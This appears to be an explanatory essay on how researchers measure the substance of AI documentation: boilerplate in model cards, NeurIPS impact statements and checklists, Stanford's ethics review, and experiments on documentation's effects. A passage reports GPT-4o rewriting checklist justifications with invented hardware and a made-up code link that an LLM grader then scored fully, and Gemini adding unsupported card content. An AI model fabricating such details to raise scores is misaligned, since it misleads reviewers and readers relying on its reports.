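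Whether to subtract the 542 sections depends on the question. They give readers information about the emissions from training, which "More information needed" does not, so someone studying what readers can learn should keep them and report 2.0 percent. The figure for how many developers chose to write about emissions should be 0.3 percent. Liang and colleagues welcome the tools for making developers more aware of their models' carbon footprint, but they did not test whether the tools do this.

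### Measuring boilerplate by shared phrases

Researchers can't list boilerplate in advance as they can with placeholders, because developers word it in many ways. Accounting researchers have instead looked for phrases that many companies share. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, did this with annual reports from more than 15,000 companies outside the United States. Different authors rarely choose the same four words in a row, even when they discuss the same topic. A four-word phrase that appears in most companies' reports is therefore unlikely to tell readers much about any one company. Leaving out some data cleaning, the measure works as follows:

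1. Split each report into sentences and list every run of four consecutive words within a sentence.
2. Calculate the share of reports from the same country that contain each run.
3. Mark a sentence as boilerplate if it contains a run that appears in at least 60 percent of those reports.
4. Remove the mark if the sentence also contains a run that appears in more than 80 percent. Such runs are mostly ordinary connecting phrases, such as "as a result of", or wording that regulators require.
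5. Divide the number of words in marked sentences by the number of words in the report.

The table applies this to two invented limitations fields for the toxicity classifier. It assumes that the only four-word runs common enough to count are "biases present in the" and "not intended for production".

| Field | Sentence | Words | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | This model may reflect biases present in the training data. | 10 | Yes |
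| A | It is not intended for production use. | 7 | Yes |
| A | Users should evaluate the model before deployment. | 7 | No |
| B | This model may reflect biases present in the training data. | 10 | Yes |
| B | On 500 harmless comments containing the word "gay", it flagged 31 percent as toxic. | 14 | No |
| B | On harmless comments without identity terms, it flagged 6 percent. | 10 | No |

In field A, 17 of 24 words (71 percent) are counted as boilerplate, compared with 10 of 34 (29 percent) in field B. The ranking is right, but a reader would call all of field A boilerplate. The measure misses field A's last sentence only because its wording is less common.

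The measure can also count useful sentences as boilerplate. If a developer wrote that the model "may reflect biases present in the training data, 94 percent of which is in English", the measure would flag the whole sentence despite the figure. Lang and Stice-Lawrence tried exempting sentences with informative numbers, and their conclusions did not change. A second measure that can help is specificity, which *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) scores by how often a text refers to particular people, places, organizations, times or numbers. Field B has three numbers, while field A has none.

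The cutoffs would need to change for model cards. A stock phrase has many chances to appear in a long annual report, but limitations sections are short, and Liang and colleagues found disclaimers of any wording in only 11.6 percent of them. No single disclaimer phrase could come close to the 60 percent cutoff, so the original rule would miss nearly all disclaimers. A researcher should choose a lower cutoff and report how the results change with it. The researcher should also remove placeholders first, because the rule would count a template sentence left in more than 80 percent of cards as harmless.

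Changes to reused wording can be informative. *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the law professor Anne Tucker and two colleagues, describes their study of 23,828 US mutual fund disclosures from 2011 to 2022. About 80 percent of the language on investment strategy and risk stayed the same from year to year, but the funds that changed their strategy wording most also made the largest changes to their investments. Tucker and her colleagues argue that funds revise a disclosure only when they have a reason, because each revision requires a costly legal review.

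Researchers could compare successive versions of a model card in a similar way. A limitations section that stays the same after a developer retrains the model on very different data would be worth checking. A change in wording would mean less than it does in a mutual fund's disclosure, because most people who publish on Hugging Face can edit a card without asking a lawyer.

### Vague answers that need a reader

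Some entries pass every automatic check but give the reader very little information. For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) rated 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies. In one, Salesforce said it had tried to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model". That describes an actual mitigation, but Salesforce did not define demographic data or report any check for bias. A model that leaves out race can still treat racial groups differently if it uses other data correlated with race, such as addresses.

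A card for another Salesforce model, the text generator CTRL, was one of the best that Bhat and colleagues found. It described evaluations inside and outside the company before release and the steps taken against misuse. Salesforce produced both entries, so a developer's reputation or resources are a poor guide to whether a particular answer is substantive. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images, was similarly good at describing where the model fails. It listed problems that an engineer could test for before installing a camera: objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20 percent hidden, and dark scenes.

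Bhat and colleagues first tried to rate how well each document covered a topic, but their raters disagreed too often. They switched to 22 yes-or-no questions about whether it contained certain information. After some revision, agreement reached 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then clarified the three questions with the most disagreement, and agreement on those reached 0.73.

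Narrow yes-or-no questions can still separate specific answers from vague ones. About 35 percent of the documents had some discussion of ethics or bias, but fewer than 10 percent described a process for dealing with ethical issues, and fewer than 10 percent gave concrete measurements. If only the first question had been asked, most of the documents counted would have had neither a process nor measurements.

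*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found a similar gap. It checked ten model cards against 43 ethical requirements, drawn mostly from published AI guidelines. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five were for models trending on Hugging Face. The five praised cards together met 13 of the requirements, and the five trending cards together met 11. Six of the ten received credit for assessing risks, but none explained how the developer had looked for bias in the data, during training or in the output. The paper describes the treatment of limitations and risks as superficial, often no more than a note that the model might be biased. Ten cards are too few to establish how common this is, but typical cards are unlikely to do better, since half of these came from a group chosen for good documentation.

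### Cards written by language models

Language models make this sorting harder because they can fill every field with fluent text about the model being documented. In the first of two tests on their 48 cards, Toma and colleagues asked a version of Google's Gemini to move the existing text into a standard template without adding anything. It kept most of the information but added unsupported content to the ethical considerations section of 15 cards. In 10 cards, it copied the template's description of what the section should contain, so a search for ethical vocabulary would find many matches there.

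Toma and colleagues told the model to write "Not available." wherever the original card had nothing relevant. That entry is honest, but software that looks for any text would count it as a completed section. Thirteen of the 48 cards had no ethical content, so the correct completion rate for that section was 73 percent, while the software would report 100 percent. Chakraborti and colleagues' list of placeholders would not catch the phrase, and researchers will have to keep extending such lists as new tools appear.

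In the second test, Toma and colleagues removed the original cards and had a newer version of Gemini write replacements from each model's files and research paper. The number of cards explaining how developers had prepared their evaluation data rose from 12 to 28, which saves readers from searching the paper for it. But the number with recommendations fell from 45 to 37, and the number with caveats from 45 to 36. Software like this could therefore fill in more of the technical fields while leaving more gaps in the fields that require judgment.

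The generated cards were fairly accurate. Language models acting as judges found no errors in 26 of the 48, and one to three faulty sections in each of the others. However, one judge was the model that had written the cards, and the researchers did not check the flagged errors by hand. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

A card with more fields filled in is not always better. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared cards that ten language models wrote from research papers with reference cards. Google's Gemma 3 27B filled 73 percent of the model card fields that the reference cards filled, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini filled 22 percent. Yet the language models that judged the cards gave GPT-5 Mini a higher average quality score, 4.28 out of 5 against 3.94.

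Models can also agree on answers that have no substance. When three models independently drafted the reference cards, their answers on ethical considerations were among the most alike. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the sources lacking information, which led the models to write similar placeholder answers. Human judgment is an imperfect check too, as two doctoral students' scores for the same cards had a correlation of only 0.44.

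Better models will fix many of these errors, but a developer could still publish a perfectly accurate generated card without reading it. Hugging Face keeps an edit history for each repository, so a researcher can check whether anyone changed a generated section after it was uploaded, but not what the developer revised or considered before then.

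## What authors wrote when conferences and funders required an answer

Most of the model cards counted so far were voluntary, so developers could leave fields blank. Machine learning conferences have made some questions mandatory. Researchers in the field publish mainly through conferences, so organizers can require answers from nearly all of them, including many who build commercial models. At NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, 39 percent of the papers accepted in 2020 had at least one author from industry.

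### The NeurIPS 2020 broader impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact". Authors had to cover ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes" (quoted in Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*). The statement did not count toward the page limit.

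The penalty for a poor statement was unclear. NeurIPS told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. About 9 percent of submissions left the section out, although accepted papers had to include it in the final version. NeurIPS also let authors decline by writing "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" if they thought their theoretical work had no foreseeable impact.

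Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analyzed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. They treated any statement over 60 words as an attempt to answer and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. By their count, 185 papers (10 percent) opted out. They found 74 of the short statements ambiguous and classed 45 of those as opt-outs, so other readers might have put the rate between 7 and 11 percent.

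The median statement was 138 words long and the mean was 169, about one paragraph. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper introducing the language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analyzing misuse, fairness and similar issues.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and grouped passages by theme until new statements added little. Some authors discussed only what their method would do for other researchers. Others wrote that their work had no negative impacts, or listed benefits and added a short caveat at the end. One team ended with boilerplate, writing that any reinforcement learning method "runs the risk of being applied to military activities".

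They did not report what share of authors discussed harms. Ashurst and colleagues tried to measure the balance by counting words. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call this a crude proxy, because an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any of these words. Still, the result agrees with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found by reading.

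Recommendations for reducing harm were less common than descriptions of impact. In the sample of 300, 20.7 percent of statements suggested ways to make AI safer or more effective, from checking a model's assumptions to regulating deepfakes. Fairness recommendations appeared in 6.3 percent and privacy recommendations in 5.3 percent, and these categories may overlap. About 24 percent of statements indicated who should act, often practitioners, companies or policymakers, and 7.3 percent made a recommendation without naming anyone. Roughly three in ten statements therefore made a recommendation, but much of the recommended work was for other people. Neither study counted how many authors changed their own method or release plan because of a harm they identified.

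Nanayakkara and colleagues infer from the wording of the statements that most authors wrote them near the end of the project, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule requiring them when much of the work was well advanced. In a survey of 50 researchers that they cite, most had spent less than two hours on the statement. Some valued having to think about the question, and 16 percent sought outside help.

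### When "no foreseeable impact" is a fair answer

Some researchers object that theoretical work has no foreseeable impact. A proof about how quickly a general algorithm reaches a solution may have no predictable consequences, and pressing its author to name one would only produce more boilerplate.

The pattern of opt-outs partly supports authors who claimed the exemption. Ashurst and colleagues found that 25 percent of theory papers and 24 percent of optimization papers opted out, compared with 2 percent of papers on applications. If authors had used the exemption mainly to save time, the rates would probably have been closer together.

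But teams that called their work theoretical didn't always rule out consequences. Of the 300 statements sampled, 27 cited the theoretical nature of the work as a reason to expect no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. Another 30 described the work as theoretical but still mentioned possible or indirect consequences. One of those teams thought its results could help designers of security tools prevent leaks of private information.

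NeurIPS later gave authors a more usable rule. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024) reprints the conference's 2024 guidelines, which tell authors to explain a null answer on societal impact and to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application. For example, authors who improve image generators should mention deepfakes, because better generators lead directly to better deepfakes. NeurIPS does not expect authors to mention that a generic method for optimizing neural networks could help someone train a deepfake model faster.

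The table applies this rule to three null answers. NeurIPS supplied the wording of the first, and the other two are invented.

| Null answer | What the paper contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." | Not known | Undecided, because the author gives no reason to check |
| "We prove a speed limit for a general class of algorithms and train no model." | The proof and nothing else | Justified, because the reason is specific and true |
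| "Our work is purely theoretical." | A proof, and an introduction promising more accurate face recognition | Evasive, because the authors themselves foresee a use |

As the last row suggests, a quick way to check a null answer is to compare it with the benefits the paper claims elsewhere. An author who can foresee a hospital using the method can also consider what happens if it fails there. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors ruled out harms because their work was theoretical, then discussed its benefits.

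### The checklist that replaced the statement

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, after its chairs concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could no longer meet the requirement by describing only benefits, but they could now truthfully answer "no" without having considered any harm. Any discussion they wrote counted toward the page limit, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements.

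By 2024 the NeurIPS checklist had 15 questions, including one about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors must justify every answer in one or two sentences, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but a "no" or "NA" is generally not grounds for rejection. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) includes a copy of the checklist with its instructions.

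These rules protect candid authors, but the only automatic penalty is for leaving the form out. The instructions define "NA" as either "not applicable" or "not available", so a team that used no human subjects can give the same answer as a team that could not find a dataset's license. Readers need the justification to tell them apart.

The fullest count of checklist answers comes from EMNLP, a large language-processing conference that published its accepted papers' checklists in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 3,214 of them for *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* In the main track, 57.8 percent of answers were "yes", 11.3 percent "no" and 30.9 percent "N/A". Authors answered "yes" to questions about reproducing their experiments much more often than to questions about ethics. About 53 percent did not report discussing the potential risks of their work, even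 though that question was mandatory for every paper.

Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as dismissing risks, which goes too far for some of them. The question is whether the paper discusses risks, so an author who saw a risk but did not write about it should answer "no".

They also examined 2,074 "no" answers that required an explanation. About 45 percent of the explanations had ten words or fewer, including 213 that were blank. Word count is a rough test of quality, since a six-word explanation such as "We release no data or models" may fully answer a question about licensing. Blank explanations are harder to defend, and they were most common on the risk question, at 17.1 percent.

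Even a "yes" may be wrong. In 281 main-track checklists (15.5 percent, though the abstract gives 6 percent), authors contradicted themselves, for example by denying that they had used or created any datasets, models or similar materials and then claiming to have documented them. Other authors claimed to have discussed risks but cited a limitations section that covered only technical problems. Software could catch the contradictions at submission, but someone has to read the paper to catch the misleading citations.

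An earlier checklist gives a better idea of how many answers are false. NeurIPS 2019 required authors to say whether their code was available, and 38.8 percent said it was. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, report that the figure fell to 27.7 percent when at least one reviewer checked. Some reviewers may have missed a link, but up to three in ten of the "yes" answers were false. Claims about societal impact are much harder to check than code availability, which takes a minute to verify.

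Magnusson and colleagues analyzed 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those with all "yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend predicted. The researchers suspect that some authors ticked every box without checking, and they take the lower acceptance rate as a sign that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklist answers.

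Reporting seemed to improve after the checklist was introduced. Eight of ten items were more common than in 50 papers from 2018 that researchers had checked by hand. But authors reported the later figures themselves, so part of the increase may be exaggeration. Rates barely changed over the following year.

Reviewers disagree about how useful the answers are. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34 percent of NeurIPS 2019 reviewers found them useful for evaluating a paper. In 2021, 77 percent of reviewers at two language-processing conferences rated them "somewhat" or "very" useful.

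### An assistant that checks the answers

In 2024 NeurIPS let authors use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to check their papers before submission. For each checklist question, it generated written feedback and a score based on the paper, the answer and the justification. Only the authors saw the results. Authors ran 234 papers and their checklists through the assistant, including some repeats, and the feedback included suggested improvements on 8 to 13 of the 15 questions each time.

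About 70 percent of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant said they would revise their paper or checklist. The planned revisions were mostly small. Of the 35 survey responses that described a change, 14 mentioned better justifications in the checklist, 6 mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing, and no more than two mentioned the discussion of limitations.

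Authors ran 40 papers through the assistant twice. In 39 of them, they had rewritten at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. In three cases they changed their answer on societal impact from "NA" to "yes". Goldberg and colleagues compared the checklists but did not establish how much the papers had changed, so some authors may only have learned to fill in the form better.

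They then tested whether someone could raise the scores without changing the paper. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, rewrite only the justifications in up to three rounds, using the assistant's feedback. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some rewrites described hardware that wasn't in the paper or included a made-up web address for the code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks.

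The assistant had the paper's text and could have detected that it didn't mention the hardware. A current model would probably catch more such invented details, but authors can also use current models to write more convincing ones. A conference that wants to automate the check would do better to have software look for specific evidence, such as a working link or a named test with a result, than to have it grade how thorough a justification sounds.

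### What authors changed after reviewers objected

Conferences have since put more weight on human reviewers. The ICML 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), asks whether the authors have addressed limitations and potential negative societal impact, and encourages reviewers to reward candor. At ICLR, reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied what authors did after such a flag. ICLR publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects, so the researchers could search elsewhere for later versions of flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. They matched 446 pairs by hand and compared the parts that the reviewer had objected to.

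| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the objection | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, authors had removed identifying details from data, obtained consent or added a safety evaluation. Nishi and colleagues also read the full exchange with reviewers in 25 cases. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author interviewed by Nishi and colleagues called peer review "really about an editorial process".

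The 17 percent figure could understate or overstate the flag's effect. It leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of the flag, as well as flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have had more reason to comply. Some objections may have been mistaken and not worth acting on. But authors revise rejected papers anyway, and without a comparison group of unflagged papers we can't tell how many of the 76 changes were due to the flag. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, so that new reviewers can follow up.

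Many publishers now also require authors to disclose whether they used AI tools in their research, but give little guidance on what to write. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 medical education articles in which only 2.5 percent had such a disclosure, and a survey in which 81 percent of researchers reported using AI in their work. The gap is too large to be explained mainly by differences between the two groups. In the paper's own trial with 31 authors, a structured form produced statements that were 127 characters longer on average and covered more of the expected points. A form can evidently help willing authors give fuller answers, but the trial did not test whether those answers were true or whether reluctant authors would use the form.

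### Stanford's review before funding

Conferences ask their questions when the research is almost finished, while funders can ask before it starts. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' forms tend to emphasize public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to raise harms. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, asks applicants for AI grants about harms and withholds the money until the review is complete.

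Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

1. Applicants submit a short statement, often about a page, with their grant proposal. They describe risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain how they will reduce those risks and which design decisions follow.
2. The funding program chooses the proposals it wants to support on merit.
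3. At least two faculty members from different fields read each of these proposals and comment on the risks and the planned mitigations.
4. The panel either recommends funding or asks the applicants to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The program releases the money after the panel reports back. It keeps the final decision, but the panel can recommend against funding.

In early statements, applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organizers began requiring them to describe how they would mitigate each risk.

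The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all 6 large projects and 10 of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the smaller projects, the panelists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned, so statements alone, without knowledgeable reviewers, would have missed many risks.

One team proposed a system for detecting stress at work and wrote that it would take privacy seriously. That answer would have been enough for a conference checklist, but the panel reviewing the proposal sent it back and asked for specific design features. The team replied with a plan for protecting its data. The plan didn't settle how employers might use the technology later, so the team also promised to explain the privacy features in every paper on the project. A group building AI tutors made a firmer commitment, which was to design its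 system assuming a teacher would be in the room.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 smaller projects and received replies from 23. Of those who replied, 58 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 77 percent) said the Stanford Ethics and Society Review had influenced their project's design. If it influenced none of the other 12 projects, the share falls to roughly 38 percent.

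The interviews support a more cautious conclusion, because the researchers had to say what had changed. Of the 16 people interviewed, 4 could identify a concrete change. One team had reorganized its whole study of smart buildings around privacy. Another 6 were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work, and 5 reported no change. The remaining person thought the review could have made a difference, but the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already finished.

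All of this is self-reported by people whose funding had depended on the process. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because of the ethics review. They also had no comparison group and interviewed researchers too early to see whether they kept to the mitigations they had promised. The program planned to revisit the commitments in annual grant reports, which could supply some of that evidence. Stanford has at least kept the review going, and Waeiss, Huang and colleagues draw on five years of running it as a condition of AI grants in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*.

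The Stanford results look better than those from the conferences, but the two approaches differ in several ways. Stanford's applicants answered before the work began, had to propose mitigations, received feedback from an expert panel and could not get their funding until they had addressed it. The survey cannot show which of these differences mattered most, or whether the written statement would have achieved much without the panel.

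## How to test whether a template changed what developers do

Researchers who went through Stanford's ethics review said it had changed their projects, but nobody knows what they would have done without it. Claims that a template changed developers' behavior have the same problem. Testing such a claim requires measuring the relevant behavior and comparing it with that of similar developers who didn't use the template.

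### Disclosing more, choosing differently and mitigating

A template can lead developers to disclose more, lead readers to choose other models, or lead developers to mitigate harms. Each effect needs its own data, though people often take evidence for one as evidence for another. The examples in the table are for the toxicity classifier.

| Outcome | Data that would show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
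| Developers disclose more | Documentation from before and after, counting models that have none | More developers report how often harmless comments containing "gay" get flagged |
| Readers choose differently | Downloads, purchases or adoption decisions, with a record of what readers saw | Users move to a classifier that flags fewer such comments |
| Developers mitigate | The model, data or release plan from before and after the developer used the template | The next version flags fewer such comments in the same test |

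Mitigation is the hardest outcome to measure, because someone has to run the same test on the old model and the new one. This is often possible on Hugging Face, where repositories keep their history. When a company offers a model only through its own service, outsiders lose access to old versions once the company retires them. They may have to rely on the company's account of a fix, and the company might have planned that fix even without the template.

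A developer who finds a serious fault while filling in a template may decide not to release the model, and then may never publish a card. Researchers who look only at published cards would miss this mitigation, which could be the template's strongest effect.

### Difference-in-differences

When researchers can't run a randomized trial, they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change in a similar group that is not. Suppose a platform makes developers of English toxicity classifiers fill in a template that asks how often their model flags harmless comments containing identity terms. Developers of Spanish classifiers don't have to. Researchers test models from both groups just before the rule and a year later, and get these invented results:

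| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English classifiers (template) | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Spanish classifiers (no template) | 28% | 23% | −5 points |

Someone who looked only at the English models would credit the template with a 10-point improvement. But the Spanish models improved by 5 points without it, perhaps because better training data became available to everyone. The method subtracts that shared improvement:

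Effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Here that is (20 − 30) − (23 − 28) = −5, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 5 percentage points.

Researchers usually estimate the same quantity with a regression:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × (Treated × After)

Y is the rate of wrongly flagged comments. "Treated" is 1 for English models and 0 for Spanish ones, and "After" is 1 once the rule applies and 0 before. In the example, β₀ is the starting rate for Spanish models, 28. β₁ is how much higher English models started, 2 points, and β₂ is the change that both groups share, −5 points. β₃ is the effect of the template, also −5 points. Writing the comparison as a regression gives a margin of error and lets researchers control for other differences, such as model size.

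All of this depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the template, the English rate would have changed by as much as the Spanish rate did. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the two rates moved together before the rule. If the English rate had fallen from 40 to 30 percent in the year before the rule, while the Spanish rate fell from 33 to 28, English models were already improving 5 points a year faster. In that case, the template probably had no effect.

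Even if the two groups matched well in earlier years, the estimate can be wrong. A new public collection of English comments might appear in the same month as the rule and help only the English models, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low if a company that makes classifiers in both languages found a fault while filling in the English template and fixed both models, because the control group would then improve too.

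### The download experiment

Liang and colleagues used difference-in-differences in their experiment on 42 Hugging Face models. They sampled the models from the platform's 5,000 most downloaded, choosing ones created in 2021 or 2022 that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

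The researchers uploaded 26 cards in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. For each batch, they compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Their control group was 92 randomly chosen models that met the same conditions and received no new card. They divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average so that a few very popular models wouldn't dominate. The parallel-trends assumption is therefore that, without the new cards, downloads in both groups would have grown by the same percentage on average.

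| Batch | Models with new cards (95% interval) | Control models |
|---|---|---|
| 26 models | +2.2% (−1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
| 16 models | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | No significant change |

In the larger batch, the estimated effect is 2.2 minus 2.4, or −0.2 percentage points, which is close to zero. In the smaller batch, downloads clearly grew more than in the control group (p = 0.01). Across all 42 models, the average increase was about 12 percent, and roughly nine-tenths of it came from the smaller batch's 16 models.

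If detailed cards attract users, they should have done so in both batches. Judging by the published intervals, the gap between 2.2 and 29.0 percent is hard to attribute to chance, so the batches probably differed in some other way. A few fast-growing models could explain the difference. If downloads had doubled for 4 of the 16 models and grown by 5 percent for the other 12, the average increase would have been about 29 percent.

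Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch because fewer people were downloading models. In 2022 the holiday fell on November 24, within the three follow-up weeks of both batches, so it doesn't explain why downloads grew in only one. A general drop in downloads would also have affected the control models, and the method would have subtracted it. The control models' downloads rose slightly in that period. Thanksgiving could still have mattered if the people who read cards were away while automated downloads continued, but that should have weakened the smaller batch's result too.

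Liang and colleagues don't report whether the two groups were growing at the same rate before November, or whether the 42 models were picked at random, as the controls were. If the employee tended to choose models that were attracting attention, those models might have gained users even without a card.

Even a flawless version of this experiment would only test how readers respond. A researcher wrote the cards, the developers did nothing, and the study measured downloads, not whether any model became less harmful. Each model also got a whole card at once, so the study can't separate the appeal of clearer instructions from any deterrent effect of the limitations section.

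Forty minutes per card is long enough to collect what people already know about a model, but hardly long enough to test it for bias. A developer who wrote a card this quickly would be unlikely to discover a new fault.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) is the closest thing to an experiment on mitigation. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers, including eight students, a dataset and asked them to plan a project for a jewelry chain. The chain wanted software to detect faces in its stores, and later to recognize repeat offenders and spot "suspicious behavior". The engineers had about 25 minutes to explore the material and decide what to do next, thinking aloud as they worked.

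Boyd built several ethical problems into the job. Of the 171 photographs Boyd selected, about 89 percent appeared to show white people and 71 percent appeared to show men. Face recognition trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else. The people in the photographs hadn't necessarily agreed to this use, and the store's customers would be under surveillance.

Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random. The datasheet disclosed that the data came mostly from white men and that the subjects might not have consented. Ten of the 11 opened it without being prompted, although three remarked on its length and set it aside for a while.

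Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before anyone asked, compared with 4 of the 12 without one. The difference is promising, but the sample is very small. If the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time.

The details make a real effect more plausible. Four of the seven first raised a problem while reading the datasheet. The other three, like all four of the engineers without a datasheet, first raised one while looking at the photographs or the job description. The two groups were therefore about equally good at spotting problems in the shared material, and the whole difference came from people who were reading the datasheet when they first raised a problem.

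Some engineers reacted to ordinary facts. One began to think about bias after reading how the images had been selected, which supports the decision by Gebru and colleagues to ask for facts throughout the datasheet. Another read the document from start to finish and at first joked that much of it didn't matter for the task. That engineer's tone changed on reading that nobody had analyzed the impact on the people pictured: "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Evidently, a plain negative answer can be useful to a reader when the question is specific.

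Evidence on what the engineers would do about the problems is much weaker. All four who considered replacing the dataset had the datasheet. That would happen by chance only about 4 percent of the time, but it is one of many possible comparisons in these interviews. Engineers without a datasheet more often proposed having a person check the system's decisions (four versus two), and one of them considered stopping the project.

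Engineers who noticed a problem also didn't always find a good remedy. Many worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything about it. One engineer planned to make up for the shortage of dark-skinned faces by automatically darkening photographs of light-skinned people. Another, who had a datasheet, had the same idea but dropped it after realizing that facial features differ too.

Boyd recorded only what the engineers said they would do. They had no client and no deadline after the session. The sessions took place in July 2020, when protests over the police killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news. Boyd also points out that engineers without a datasheet may have noticed problems but thought them irrelevant to the task. When the interviewer finally asked about ethical or legal issues, 22 of the 23 engineers could name at least one, and the other had been given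 a datasheet but hadn't read it.

The engineers in this experiment read a datasheet that somebody else had filled in, including its warnings. The experiment therefore tests whether disclosure helps developers who build on the data, but not whether the dataset's creators would have noticed the same problems while writing the datasheet. Boyd suggests that just asking engineers about ethics could help, but warns that asking the same question in every form or meeting might eventually produce a habitual "no".

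### What developers say happens while they write

Interviews can show whether developers do the kind of thinking that might lead to a mitigation, though they can't measure a template's effect. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative AI models on platforms such as Hugging Face. Most had adapted existing models, and two had built large models from scratch.

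Many developers were unsure what to write. One said he would evaluate "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document" and considered bias and toxicity too dependent on culture to measure. Another tested his model for gender, race and age bias because a widely used test was easy to add to his code, but left out hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because he rarely saw companies report them. These two developers documented what they could easily measure, so an empty field in a template might have done little to make them look for a new kind of fault.

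Other developers lacked the training. One at a university said that people who build models don't really know where to start with evaluating harmful output. His team tried informal testing, but could only warn readers that such models tend to hallucinate. At one company, an ethics team tested the model and helped write the section on bias and risks. The developer who described this said it was the only section that developers hadn't written. That probably made the section better, but it also meant that the people best placed to fix the model weren't answering the questions.

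Responsibility for testing was just as unclear. One developer saw no need to report bias because the training dataset was public and somebody else was probably examining it. Another told users to check the model's quality for their own purposes. Both positions are reasonable up to a point, since a model's performance depends on where people use it, but the model goes untested if everyone leaves the testing to someone else.

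Developers also worried about the consequences of being honest. One asked, "Why would anyone want to share their weaknesses?" A developer at a startup thought it was technically possible to measure bias or hallucinations, but his company had prioritized efficiency because that was what it was selling. Some withheld details about training data because it included copyrighted material or because competitors might use it. Others had written about ethics at length and heard nothing back. One team had removed content from its training data at the owners' request and tried to provoke harmful output, but got no positive feedback on its section about bias and limitations.

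That team did mitigate a harm, and the mitigation appears alongside its documentation work. But Tang and colleagues don't establish whether a template question led anyone to remove the content. The team may have removed it for legal or ethical reasons and described the removal afterward.

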